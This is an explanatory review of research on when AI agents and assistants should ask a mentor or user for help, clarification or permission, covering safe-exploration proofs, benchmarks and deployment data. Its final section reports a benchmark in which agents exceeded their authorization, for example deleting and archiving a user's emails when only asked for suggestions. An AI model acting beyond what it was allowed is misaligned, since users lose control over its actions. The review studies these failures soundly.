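| Planned steps | Questions | Mistakes | Most that one mistake adds to the risk | Total added risk |
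|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 (32% of steps) | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 million | 100,000 (10%) | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 32 million (3%) | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |

An agent with a longer life ahead makes more mistakes, but its total risk is lower because it requires a closer match before acting alone. This does not mean that a single agent's accumulated risk falls as it ages.

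Two conditions on the policies and inputs are each enough for the guarantee, which the paper proves first for two actions and then extends to more:

- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, and the inputs are not too concentrated on a few situations. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. A rule with one cut-off, such as "refuse any dish with more than this much salt", has a VC dimension of 1.
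- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best learner. The inputs can then be anything. A cut-off on a continuous scale fails this test, because the opponent can keep presenting cases ever closer to it.

These are the same conditions under which ordinary online learning succeeds when no mistake is disastrous. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.

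### When actions have lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it leaves out the possibility that the mentor would have reached a better state. It also covers only safety, not how well the agent does its job. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limitations. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and their own actions then determine which states each of them reaches. If the mentor goes to "Heaven" and receives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent goes to "Hell" and receives 0, the agent's regret grows with every step.

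The agent acts when the situation is familiar and asks otherwise. It starts with any method that works well when mistakes are harmless, but asks instead of following that method when the situation is too different from any relevant one it has been taught about. If the policy class is of the same kind as before and local generalization also holds for the effects of actions, both the agent's average regret and its rate of asking approach zero. The earlier paper had left open whether any method could achieve this without resetting the agent.

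The method earns reward as well as avoiding disaster, even though an agent that did nothing might be perfectly safe. This is because the agent never sees payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one under which straying from the mentor's path is the catastrophe. An agent with this guarantee ends up in roughly the same states as the mentor and so earns roughly the same reward. If its total added risk is at most R under every such payoff function, its regret over T steps is at most (T + 1) · R.

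### Delegating to a safe advisor

Other methods use a prior belief about how the world works instead of the distance between situations. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state.

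The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current belief and, for a while, follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers possible gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor and learns from what she does.

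In the two-button problem, the left button is safe under the first hypothesis, and the advisor never presses the right one. The second hypothesis is the same with the buttons swapped. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor, who presses the left button. This rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent never has to delegate again.

The agent can end up doing better than its advisor, since Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. If the agent looks about 100 million rounds ahead, the bounds give about 100 delegations and a loss of about 1% of the possible reward, ignoring constants and the number of hypotheses N. But the bound on regret also grows as N^1.5, so with 1,000 hypotheses it guarantees nothing useful until the agent looks about 10¹⁸ rounds ahead. The bound may be far from tight, but adding hypotheses to make sure the true one is included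 weakens the guarantee.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. Their agent keeps the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold β, for example 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those worlds.

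An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it has a mentor. To decide whether to defer to her, it draws one possible world and one possible mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this estimated value exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if all its own plans have a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove a safety result, which they call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a fire in the kitchen. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

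(1 − β) / w_E.

Here w_E is the prior probability of an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives zero reward afterward. Before E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the imaginary one, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

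The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w_E is one in a million, the formula guarantees nothing at β = 95%. Keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the evidence would make the real world and its imaginary twin more probable. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so the same pessimism can stop an agent from being the first to do something useful.

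The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The three approaches require different knowledge and give different guarantees:

| Approach | What the designers must supply | Standard of comparison | Guarantee |
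|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when the situation is unfamiliar | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a way to measure distance between situations | The mentor | Total added risk approaches zero at a known rate; with lasting effects, so does average regret |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | A finite list of hypotheses, one of which correctly describes both the world and the advisor | The best possible policy | Average regret approaches zero at a known rate as the agent looks further ahead |
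| Pessimism with a mentor | Lists of possible worlds and mentors that include the real ones | The mentor | Eventually does at least as well, at no known rate; unlikely to be the first to cause a given event |

Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the truth and must compute the resulting beliefs, which is rarely practical in a complex world. Cohen and Hutter accept that programmers could only approximate their ideal agent. The distance-based method avoids both problems, but it still requires a known class of policies that includes the mentor's.

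### Asking about imagined dangers

A mentor shows the agent what to do where it is now. An agent can also ask about dangers before it gets near them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST, in which the agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to invent behaviour for a person to judge. The person labels each moment good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent invents four kinds of behaviour:

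- behaviour on which the networks disagree most
- behaviour that they rate highly, which exposes cases where they reward the wrong thing
- behaviour that they rate as very bad, which checks whether they have understood what is unsafe
- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged so far.

In one test, an agent trained in one corner of a square, near its goal, with a trap in the opposite corner. It then had to start from the trap's corner. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never fell in. Agents that asked only about places they had visited never learned about the trap and fell in 75% of the time.

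The invented behaviour has to be informative and realistic enough to judge. A setting λ controls the balance, and higher values keep the behaviour closer to what the model assigns a high probability. The trap task needed a low λ because the invented behaviour had to include a place the agent would hardly ever reach in training. In a car-racing game, where strange images are hard to label, the most realistic setting worked best.

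These tests used simulated people, and the agent learned its model from random movements, which might be dangerous. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people for both the exploration and the feedback. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying to avoid dangers such as falling off the edge. Judging the imagined scenes took another 10 hours. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning.

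Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring, so ReQueST had moved much of the risk from the agent to them. This is an improvement if they can explore safely, as a trained driver can on a road. When the researchers removed every unsafe run from the data, the finished agent was about as safe as one trained on all of it, so it could learn about the edge without anyone falling. The method still depends on the learned model, because an agent cannot ask about a danger that its model cannot represent.

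### Testing whether agents ask

All these methods need the agent to notice when it can't handle a situation on its own. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested this with images of handwritten digits. The agent received a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. It could also choose an eleventh action, in effect asking for help, which always gave a reward of 0.25. Asking is therefore better whenever the agent's best guess has less than a 25% chance of being right.

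After training on digits, the agents saw pictures of clothes and letters. An ordinary learner asked for help with less than 2% of the clothes. The cautious agent trained many neural networks on the same digits, drew 20 of them at a time, and planned for the lowest reward that any of the 20 predicted. Nobody told it that the eleventh action, asking for help, was safe. The networks' predictions for the other actions varied in unfamiliar cases, but all of the networks had learned that asking for help gave a reward of 0.25.

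| Pictures | How often the most cautious agent asked when planning for one picture | When planning for all the pictures together |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Digits | 2% | almost never |

Planning for all the pictures together made the agent less cautious because a network that is pessimistic about one picture may be optimistic about another, so the differences partly cancel out. An agent's average over many cases is therefore a poor measure of its caution for someone who cares about each decision separately, as a patient would. The agent also failed to ask about letters such as o, s and z, which had an unfamiliar meaning but looked like familiar digits.

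Later experiments also found that knowing when to ask is difficult. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that could hand control to an expert at any moment and take it back later. The agents had mastered their training tasks alone and then faced changed conditions with an expert they had never worked with. The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot tasks. No method was consistently best, and all performed much worse than the best policy the researchers could find. Some gap was inevitable because that policy had trained with the expert under the test conditions, but the researchers also blame the simple rules the methods used to decide when to hand over control.

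In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the helper. Their agent crossed a frozen lake full of holes, a standard test on a small grid. It measured its uncertainty by running its neural network 100 times with random parts switched off and checking how much the results varied. When its uncertainty passed a threshold, it described its position and planned move to the language model and followed the reply.

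On maps of the size the agent had trained on, help made no consistent difference. On a six-by-six map, for example, the agent scored 0.93 out of 1 alone and between 0.92 and 0.93 with most of the helpers. When the map size changed, the agent and a helper together scored as high as 0.95. The language models could hardly solve the test maps alone, so a model that is bad at a task can still give useful advice when the agent supplies a plan for it to check. The best threshold for asking depended on the helper. Agents with mid-sized models had to limit their questions to when they were very unsure, because the advice was often bad, while an agent with the largest model could ask at nearly every step on one map and still score 0.89.

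### How similar is similar enough?

The distance-based guarantees assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major unsolved problem. In their example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would treat the two as nearly identical and could wrongly apply what it had learned about one to the other.

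They reply that a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to have that description or know L, as long as it can tell how far the present case is from the nearest relevant lesson. This makes the assumption easier to meet, but someone still has to build a detector that registers the jump. A detector can miss a difference that matters, as happened with the letters that looked like digits.

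The agent may also need to ask more questions when situations have many relevant features. The bound on questions in the 2025 paper grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 10% of steps after 10,000 steps with one dimension, but only after 10²² steps with ten. It falls so slowly because in high dimensions almost every situation is far from all the earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a record of past situations so that it would not have to learn everything by asking.

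### When the mentor is wrong or away

A guarantee relative to the mentor offers little protection if the mentor is careless, because an agent that causes a catastrophe may have no regret if she would eventually have caused one herself. Plaut and colleagues reply that any high-stakes use of AI ought to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI there. Their bounds also limit how quickly an agent with an imperfect mentor becomes unsafe.

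Kosoy's agent can outperform an advisor who often makes poor choices, but only if she never makes unsafe ones. If she once took a dangerous action and no harm followed, the agent would rule out every hypothesis in which she never takes it. It could then repeat the action without asking.

The form of the question also affects how much a mentor's limitations matter. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, even if she would never stumble into such a plan herself. She may therefore answer "What would you do here?" safely but give the wrong answer to "Is this plan all right?" ReQueST depends on the second kind of question, so it suits dangers that people can recognise on sight, such as the edge of a cliff.

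The guarantees also assume that the mentor answers whenever the agent asks. If she is asleep or busy, an agent in an unfamiliar situation has to wait or take a risk, and waiting can be dangerous in a moving car. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might also learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning. Their current model does not allow this because the agent learns only from its mentor.

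## When language-model assistants ask and when they should

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without saying whether she means the men's or the women's team. The assistant can answer for one team, answer for both, or ask her which she means.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 85% chance that the user means the men's team. If training scores only the next reply, a correct answer gets 1 and a clarifying question gets 0 because it contains no answer. Guessing then has an expected score of 0.85, and it would still beat asking if the assistant were only 10% sure. A clarifying question can score above 0 only if training also counts what happens after the user replies.

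Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a strong example of this effect in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. With instructions and examples but no extra training, the small language model Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on 67% of ambiguous questions and 65% of clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. After the researchers trained it on its best direct answers, it asked on only 9% of the ambiguous questions and 2% of the clear ones.

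Training on whole conversations can still reward guessing. If developers train only on the highest-scoring conversations, many of these will contain lucky guesses by the assistant.

### Training with a price on questions

Berant and colleagues score each conversation by

accuracy − α · (clarifying questions) − β · (words in the final answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The assistant sees both costs, α and β, in its instructions, so a single model can adapt to different situations. Someone listening while driving, for instance, may prefer a short question to a long answer.

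In the Louisville example, suppose an answer about one team takes five words, an answer about both takes twelve, and any answer that covers the right team is fully accurate. The best choice depends on the two costs:

| Cost of a question (α) | Cost of a word (β) | Answer for the men's team | Answer for both teams | Ask, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 81.5 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 81.5 | 91.6 | 76.5 |
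| 20 | 5 | 60 | 40 | 55 |

The assistant learns through self-play, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant:

1. The simulated user receives an ambiguous question and one of its possible meanings, but passes on only the question.
2. The assistant answers, lists several answers or asks one clarifying question. The two models repeat this many times, with different meanings and costs.
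3. For each question and each pair of costs, the researchers find the sequence of moves that scores best on average across all the meanings.
4. They train the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence, then start again with the improved assistant.

The third step accounts for lucky guesses. A direct answer about the men's team scores very well when the user means the men's team, but its average score also includes the conversations where she doesn't.

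The trained model asked questions in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points, and 18% when it was 20. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not have this training, asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty rose, but it listed several answers too often. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model scored 54, compared with 45 for a model that always asked and 42 for one that always answered directly.

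All the users were simulated, and the assistant could ask only one question. The researchers also specified how many points of accuracy a question had to add to justify interrupting the user. A real assistant would have to estimate this for each user, which Berant and colleagues leave for later work.

### Simulating the answer before asking

REVOIR, the method described earlier for choosing between asking and acting, needs no such training. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, it makes the comparison while the conversation is going on:

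1. A language model writes down several guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. This weighted list serves as the agent's belief about θ.
2. The model drafts some possible questions. For each one, it assumes that one of its guesses is true and writes the answer that such a user would give.
3. It updates the list as if it had received that answer, chooses what to do next, and estimates how well the result would suit the user. The average over the simulated answers, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
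4. It compares this with the value of acting at once, simulating the user's correction if she can give one, and takes the better option.

The list of guesses makes the calculation possible, since nobody could enumerate everything a user might mean. But if none of the guesses is close to the truth, the simulated answers will be wrong too, and the agent may not generate the question it needs.

In a test called ADAPT, agents prepared meals in a simulated household for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The REVOIR agent satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

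REVOIR used examples of other users' preferences to get these results. Without them it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with one-eleventh of the questions. So REVOIR seems to have asked fewer questions because it chose them carefully, and to have outperformed constant asking because it knew what other people tend to like. The fine-tuned model had learned from the same kind of examples, so the comparison with it is reasonably fair.

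In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that used information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR itself with GPT-5.4-mini but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods in that comparison.

Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini was run at five levels of reasoning effort and asked very few questions above the "low" level. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning mostly to compose a better answer, and little of it to check whether they had understood the question. This would be expected of models rewarded mostly for answers, but the experiment did not test the cause.

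An assistant that remembers its user for weeks may also need to ask whether an old answer still holds. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) describe an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations and then reads a sentence saying that she now wants short summaries. She may have changed jobs or been sarcastic, or the sentence may have come from a document that someone planted. They prove that if the penalty for asking her plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the error rate of the best rule that never asks, asking is better than any such rule.

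### When people ask

People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can list every drink, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer is in the mood for. The researchers varied the number of drinks and how predictable the customer's taste was.

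People tended to name every drink when the list was short and the customer's taste was unclear, and they asked more when the list was long. If they could guess the customer's taste, they often named only the drinks they thought the customer would want.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this by expected regret, the expected loss from acting immediately, which equals the value of a perfect answer. Let ε be the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ the cost of listing everything. A partial list has an expected regret of ε and a full list has a regret of δ, so the best answer has a regret of

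min(ε, δ).

The chance of asking rises with this number. With some illustrative values:

| | Short list (δ = 0.2) | Long list (δ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Taste is predictable (ε = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Taste is unclear (ε = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The bartender has a strong reason to ask only in the bottom right cell. In the other cells, the bartender can either give a full answer easily, even when uncertain, or give a partial one that will probably be enough.

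A second experiment, with about 120 people, used requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there was some uncertainty than when there was none. Going from low to high uncertainty made no further difference. Raising the stakes, for example from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. That is less than the scenarios might seem to warrant, though people were only imagining them.

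### Asking about facts that change the plan

Unlike the bartender, who knows what the uncertainty is about, an assistant planning a day's deliveries may not know that anything is missing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether assistants find the missing facts that matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and rostering nurses. The assistant gets a request and incomplete records, while an operator knows several further facts about the day. The assistant can ask questions and use optimisation software before it submits a plan.

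In one task, the assistant has to plan rides for two vehicles. The records say that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a fact like the vehicle 2 deadline a twin.

They measure how much a hidden fact h matters by

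Δ = min over plans x of max{ loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }.

An optimal plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Δ is therefore the most that the safest plan could lose if the assistant never finds out about h, and it is 0 for a twin. Δ is similar to the value of information, but it measures the worst case and doesn't use probabilities.

How much a fact matters can depend on what else the assistant knows. Vehicle 1's early return has a Δ of 0.353 for an assistant that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, Δ rises from 0 to 0.141. Each answer may change which question is worth asking next, so an assistant can't just work through a fixed list of important questions.

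Tang and colleagues tested four models, using a simulated operator that they had calibrated on real people's replies:

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned | Average loss of first plan | Average loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
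| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were infeasible, so most failures came from missing information rather than an inability to plan. The models learned decisive facts only slightly more often than twins, which suggests they asked broadly without working out which answers could change the plan.

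Asking more questions did not solve this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins. The models improved when the operator rejected a plan and they could revise it. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. A benchmark that scored only the final plan would therefore make models that are bad at asking look better than they are.

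The benchmark may make asking harder than it is at work, because its operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Any other constraints?" gets no information, whereas a real dispatcher might mention the 10:00 deadline. The rule stops an assistant from collecting every fact at once, but it also rules out what may be the most useful question in an ordinary office.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Users often left out requirements when they asked for information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of these cases. Across all tasks and models, 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the user's requirements.

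### How simulated users distort the results

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, because people are too slow and expensive for thousands of test conversations. Tang and colleagues checked what difference this makes. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the assistant. The researchers then ran the same tasks with an ordinary language model as the operator:

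| | People | Ordinary simulated operator |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |
| First plans that could not be carried out | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plans that could not be carried out | 7.6% | 6.1% |

After a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong or gave a hint, whereas the simulated operator nearly always explained what to fix. The assistant's first plans looked worse with the simulated operator than with people, and its final plans looked slightly better, though the difference in final plans could be due to chance. The participants were not professional dispatchers, but the app gave them the hidden facts and told them whether each plan would work, so ignorance doesn't explain their short replies.

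This matters most for methods that rely on the user to correct mistakes. Suppose an assistant sees three possible meanings in a request, with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. A question costs 0.05 and a correction costs 0.10, and the assistant gets one more try if its first answer is wrong. Asking first is worth 0.95. If users correct it as fully as the simulated operator did, acting first is worth

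0.70 + 0.30 × (0.93 + 0.07 × 0.5 − 0.10) ≈ 0.96.

A bare "that's wrong" leaves two equally likely meanings, so the second try succeeds only half the time. At the rate at which people left out the correcting fact, acting first is worth

0.70 + 0.30 × (0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5 − 0.10) ≈ 0.91.

An assistant that developers tuned on simulated users would therefore answer first when it ought to ask.

This doubt applies to REVOIR's results with user corrections, since REVOIR was tested only on simulated users, though it still performed reasonably well with an inattentive one. The doubt applies less to its result on household preferences, because nobody corrected the agent in that test. That result depends on how well users answer direct questions, and the people in Ask2Decide were about as informative as the simulated operator. They gave 1.4 facts per reply, and the simulated operator gave 1.2.

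Simulated users can also give bad answers. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their replies to questions added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Agents that received a reply contradicting the task scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. A low score after a question may therefore result from the simulated user's bad answer.

Tang and colleagues built a second simulated operator, calibrated to match how often people reject a plan, give a hint or state the missing fact. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans, close to the human rate.

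### Several agents sharing one person

A person who runs several agents at once may get more questions than she can answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, which may be in the records of earlier orders.

In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. The manager is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. Searching, interrupting the manager, taking up her time and finishing late each carry a penalty.

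Every failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. If the requirement is there with probability p and each search would then find it with probability s, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

p · s · (1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − p + p · (1 − s)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the chance that a search succeeds falls from 30% for the first search to 21%, 14% and 8% for the next three. An agent with nothing else to do should search until this chance gets too low, then ask.

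An agent that still has other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the manager's answer but not while it searches. In one example, giving the agent an extra unit of work changes its best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The ability to withdraw a question can have the same effect, because it makes asking early less wasteful. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent is using the manager's time well.

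The manager also has to choose which question to answer first. An obvious method would give each question a score based on its urgency and on how likely the agent is to find the answer alone. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score can always be right, using three purchases:

| Purchase | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
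| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, for 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If she answers B while A's agent searches, that agent will probably no longer need her, and she can turn to C. A and B are the same in both cases, so any score based only on their own details would rank them the same way each time.

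Working out the best plan for many agents takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They calculate what each task would cost if it had the manager to itself, then add a charge for every pair of tasks:

charge for i and j = cost when they share her − cost of i alone − cost of j alone.

Suppose the user is available half the time, and two tasks can't proceed until she answers. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The task with the lower penalty goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the charge for that delay is 2.

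In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once before asking. These savings came mostly from deciding sensibly when each agent should search or ask. The pairwise charges saved only 1.1% compared with a method that made these decisions for each agent but ignored the others, though this saving grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

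Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out the purchases, with a script playing the manager. When she was rarely available and searching was expensive, the charges saved 11% on average, though the savings varied widely across only ten trials. The charges saved nothing when searching was expensive but she was always available.

The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know the probabilities. It also leaves out the option of acting on a guess and fixing the result later, which REVOIR was designed to evaluate. An agent sharing a busy manager will often face both problems, but no method here covers both.

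### What developers want and what deployed agents do

OpenAI's guidance largely leaves the model to judge when to ask. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Together these passages favour guessing about details and asking when a wrong guess would do damage, but they give no way to judge what counts as a detail or how much damage a wrong guess would do.

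Anthropic says it trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

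Only some of Claude's stops were about what the user wanted:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These figures show that a deployed agent asks more when the work is harder, but not that it asks at the right moments. Claude itself sorted the sessions into categories, and a planning feature in the product may have prompted some of the questions. The data run only to early 2026 and mostly cover software engineering, where users can often test and undo a change.

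Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with little experience let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to correcting them afterwards. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In a separate sample from customers' own software, only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, so letting an agent proceed and correcting it later may often be reasonable. Irreversible actions call for the stricter methods described in the last section.

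### Asking for permission

An agent that knows what a user wants may still need to ask permission before doing it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing important, but the agent has done more than she asked.

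Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and turned them into 286 test tasks. They ran four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

The tasks were based on situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and by design they left the forbidden action technically possible, so the results do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). They overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%). Ordinary pressures in the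 task led to more violations (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, so asking may have stopped some violations directly. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. To find out how much asking itself helps, researchers would have to require it in some runs and prevent it in others.
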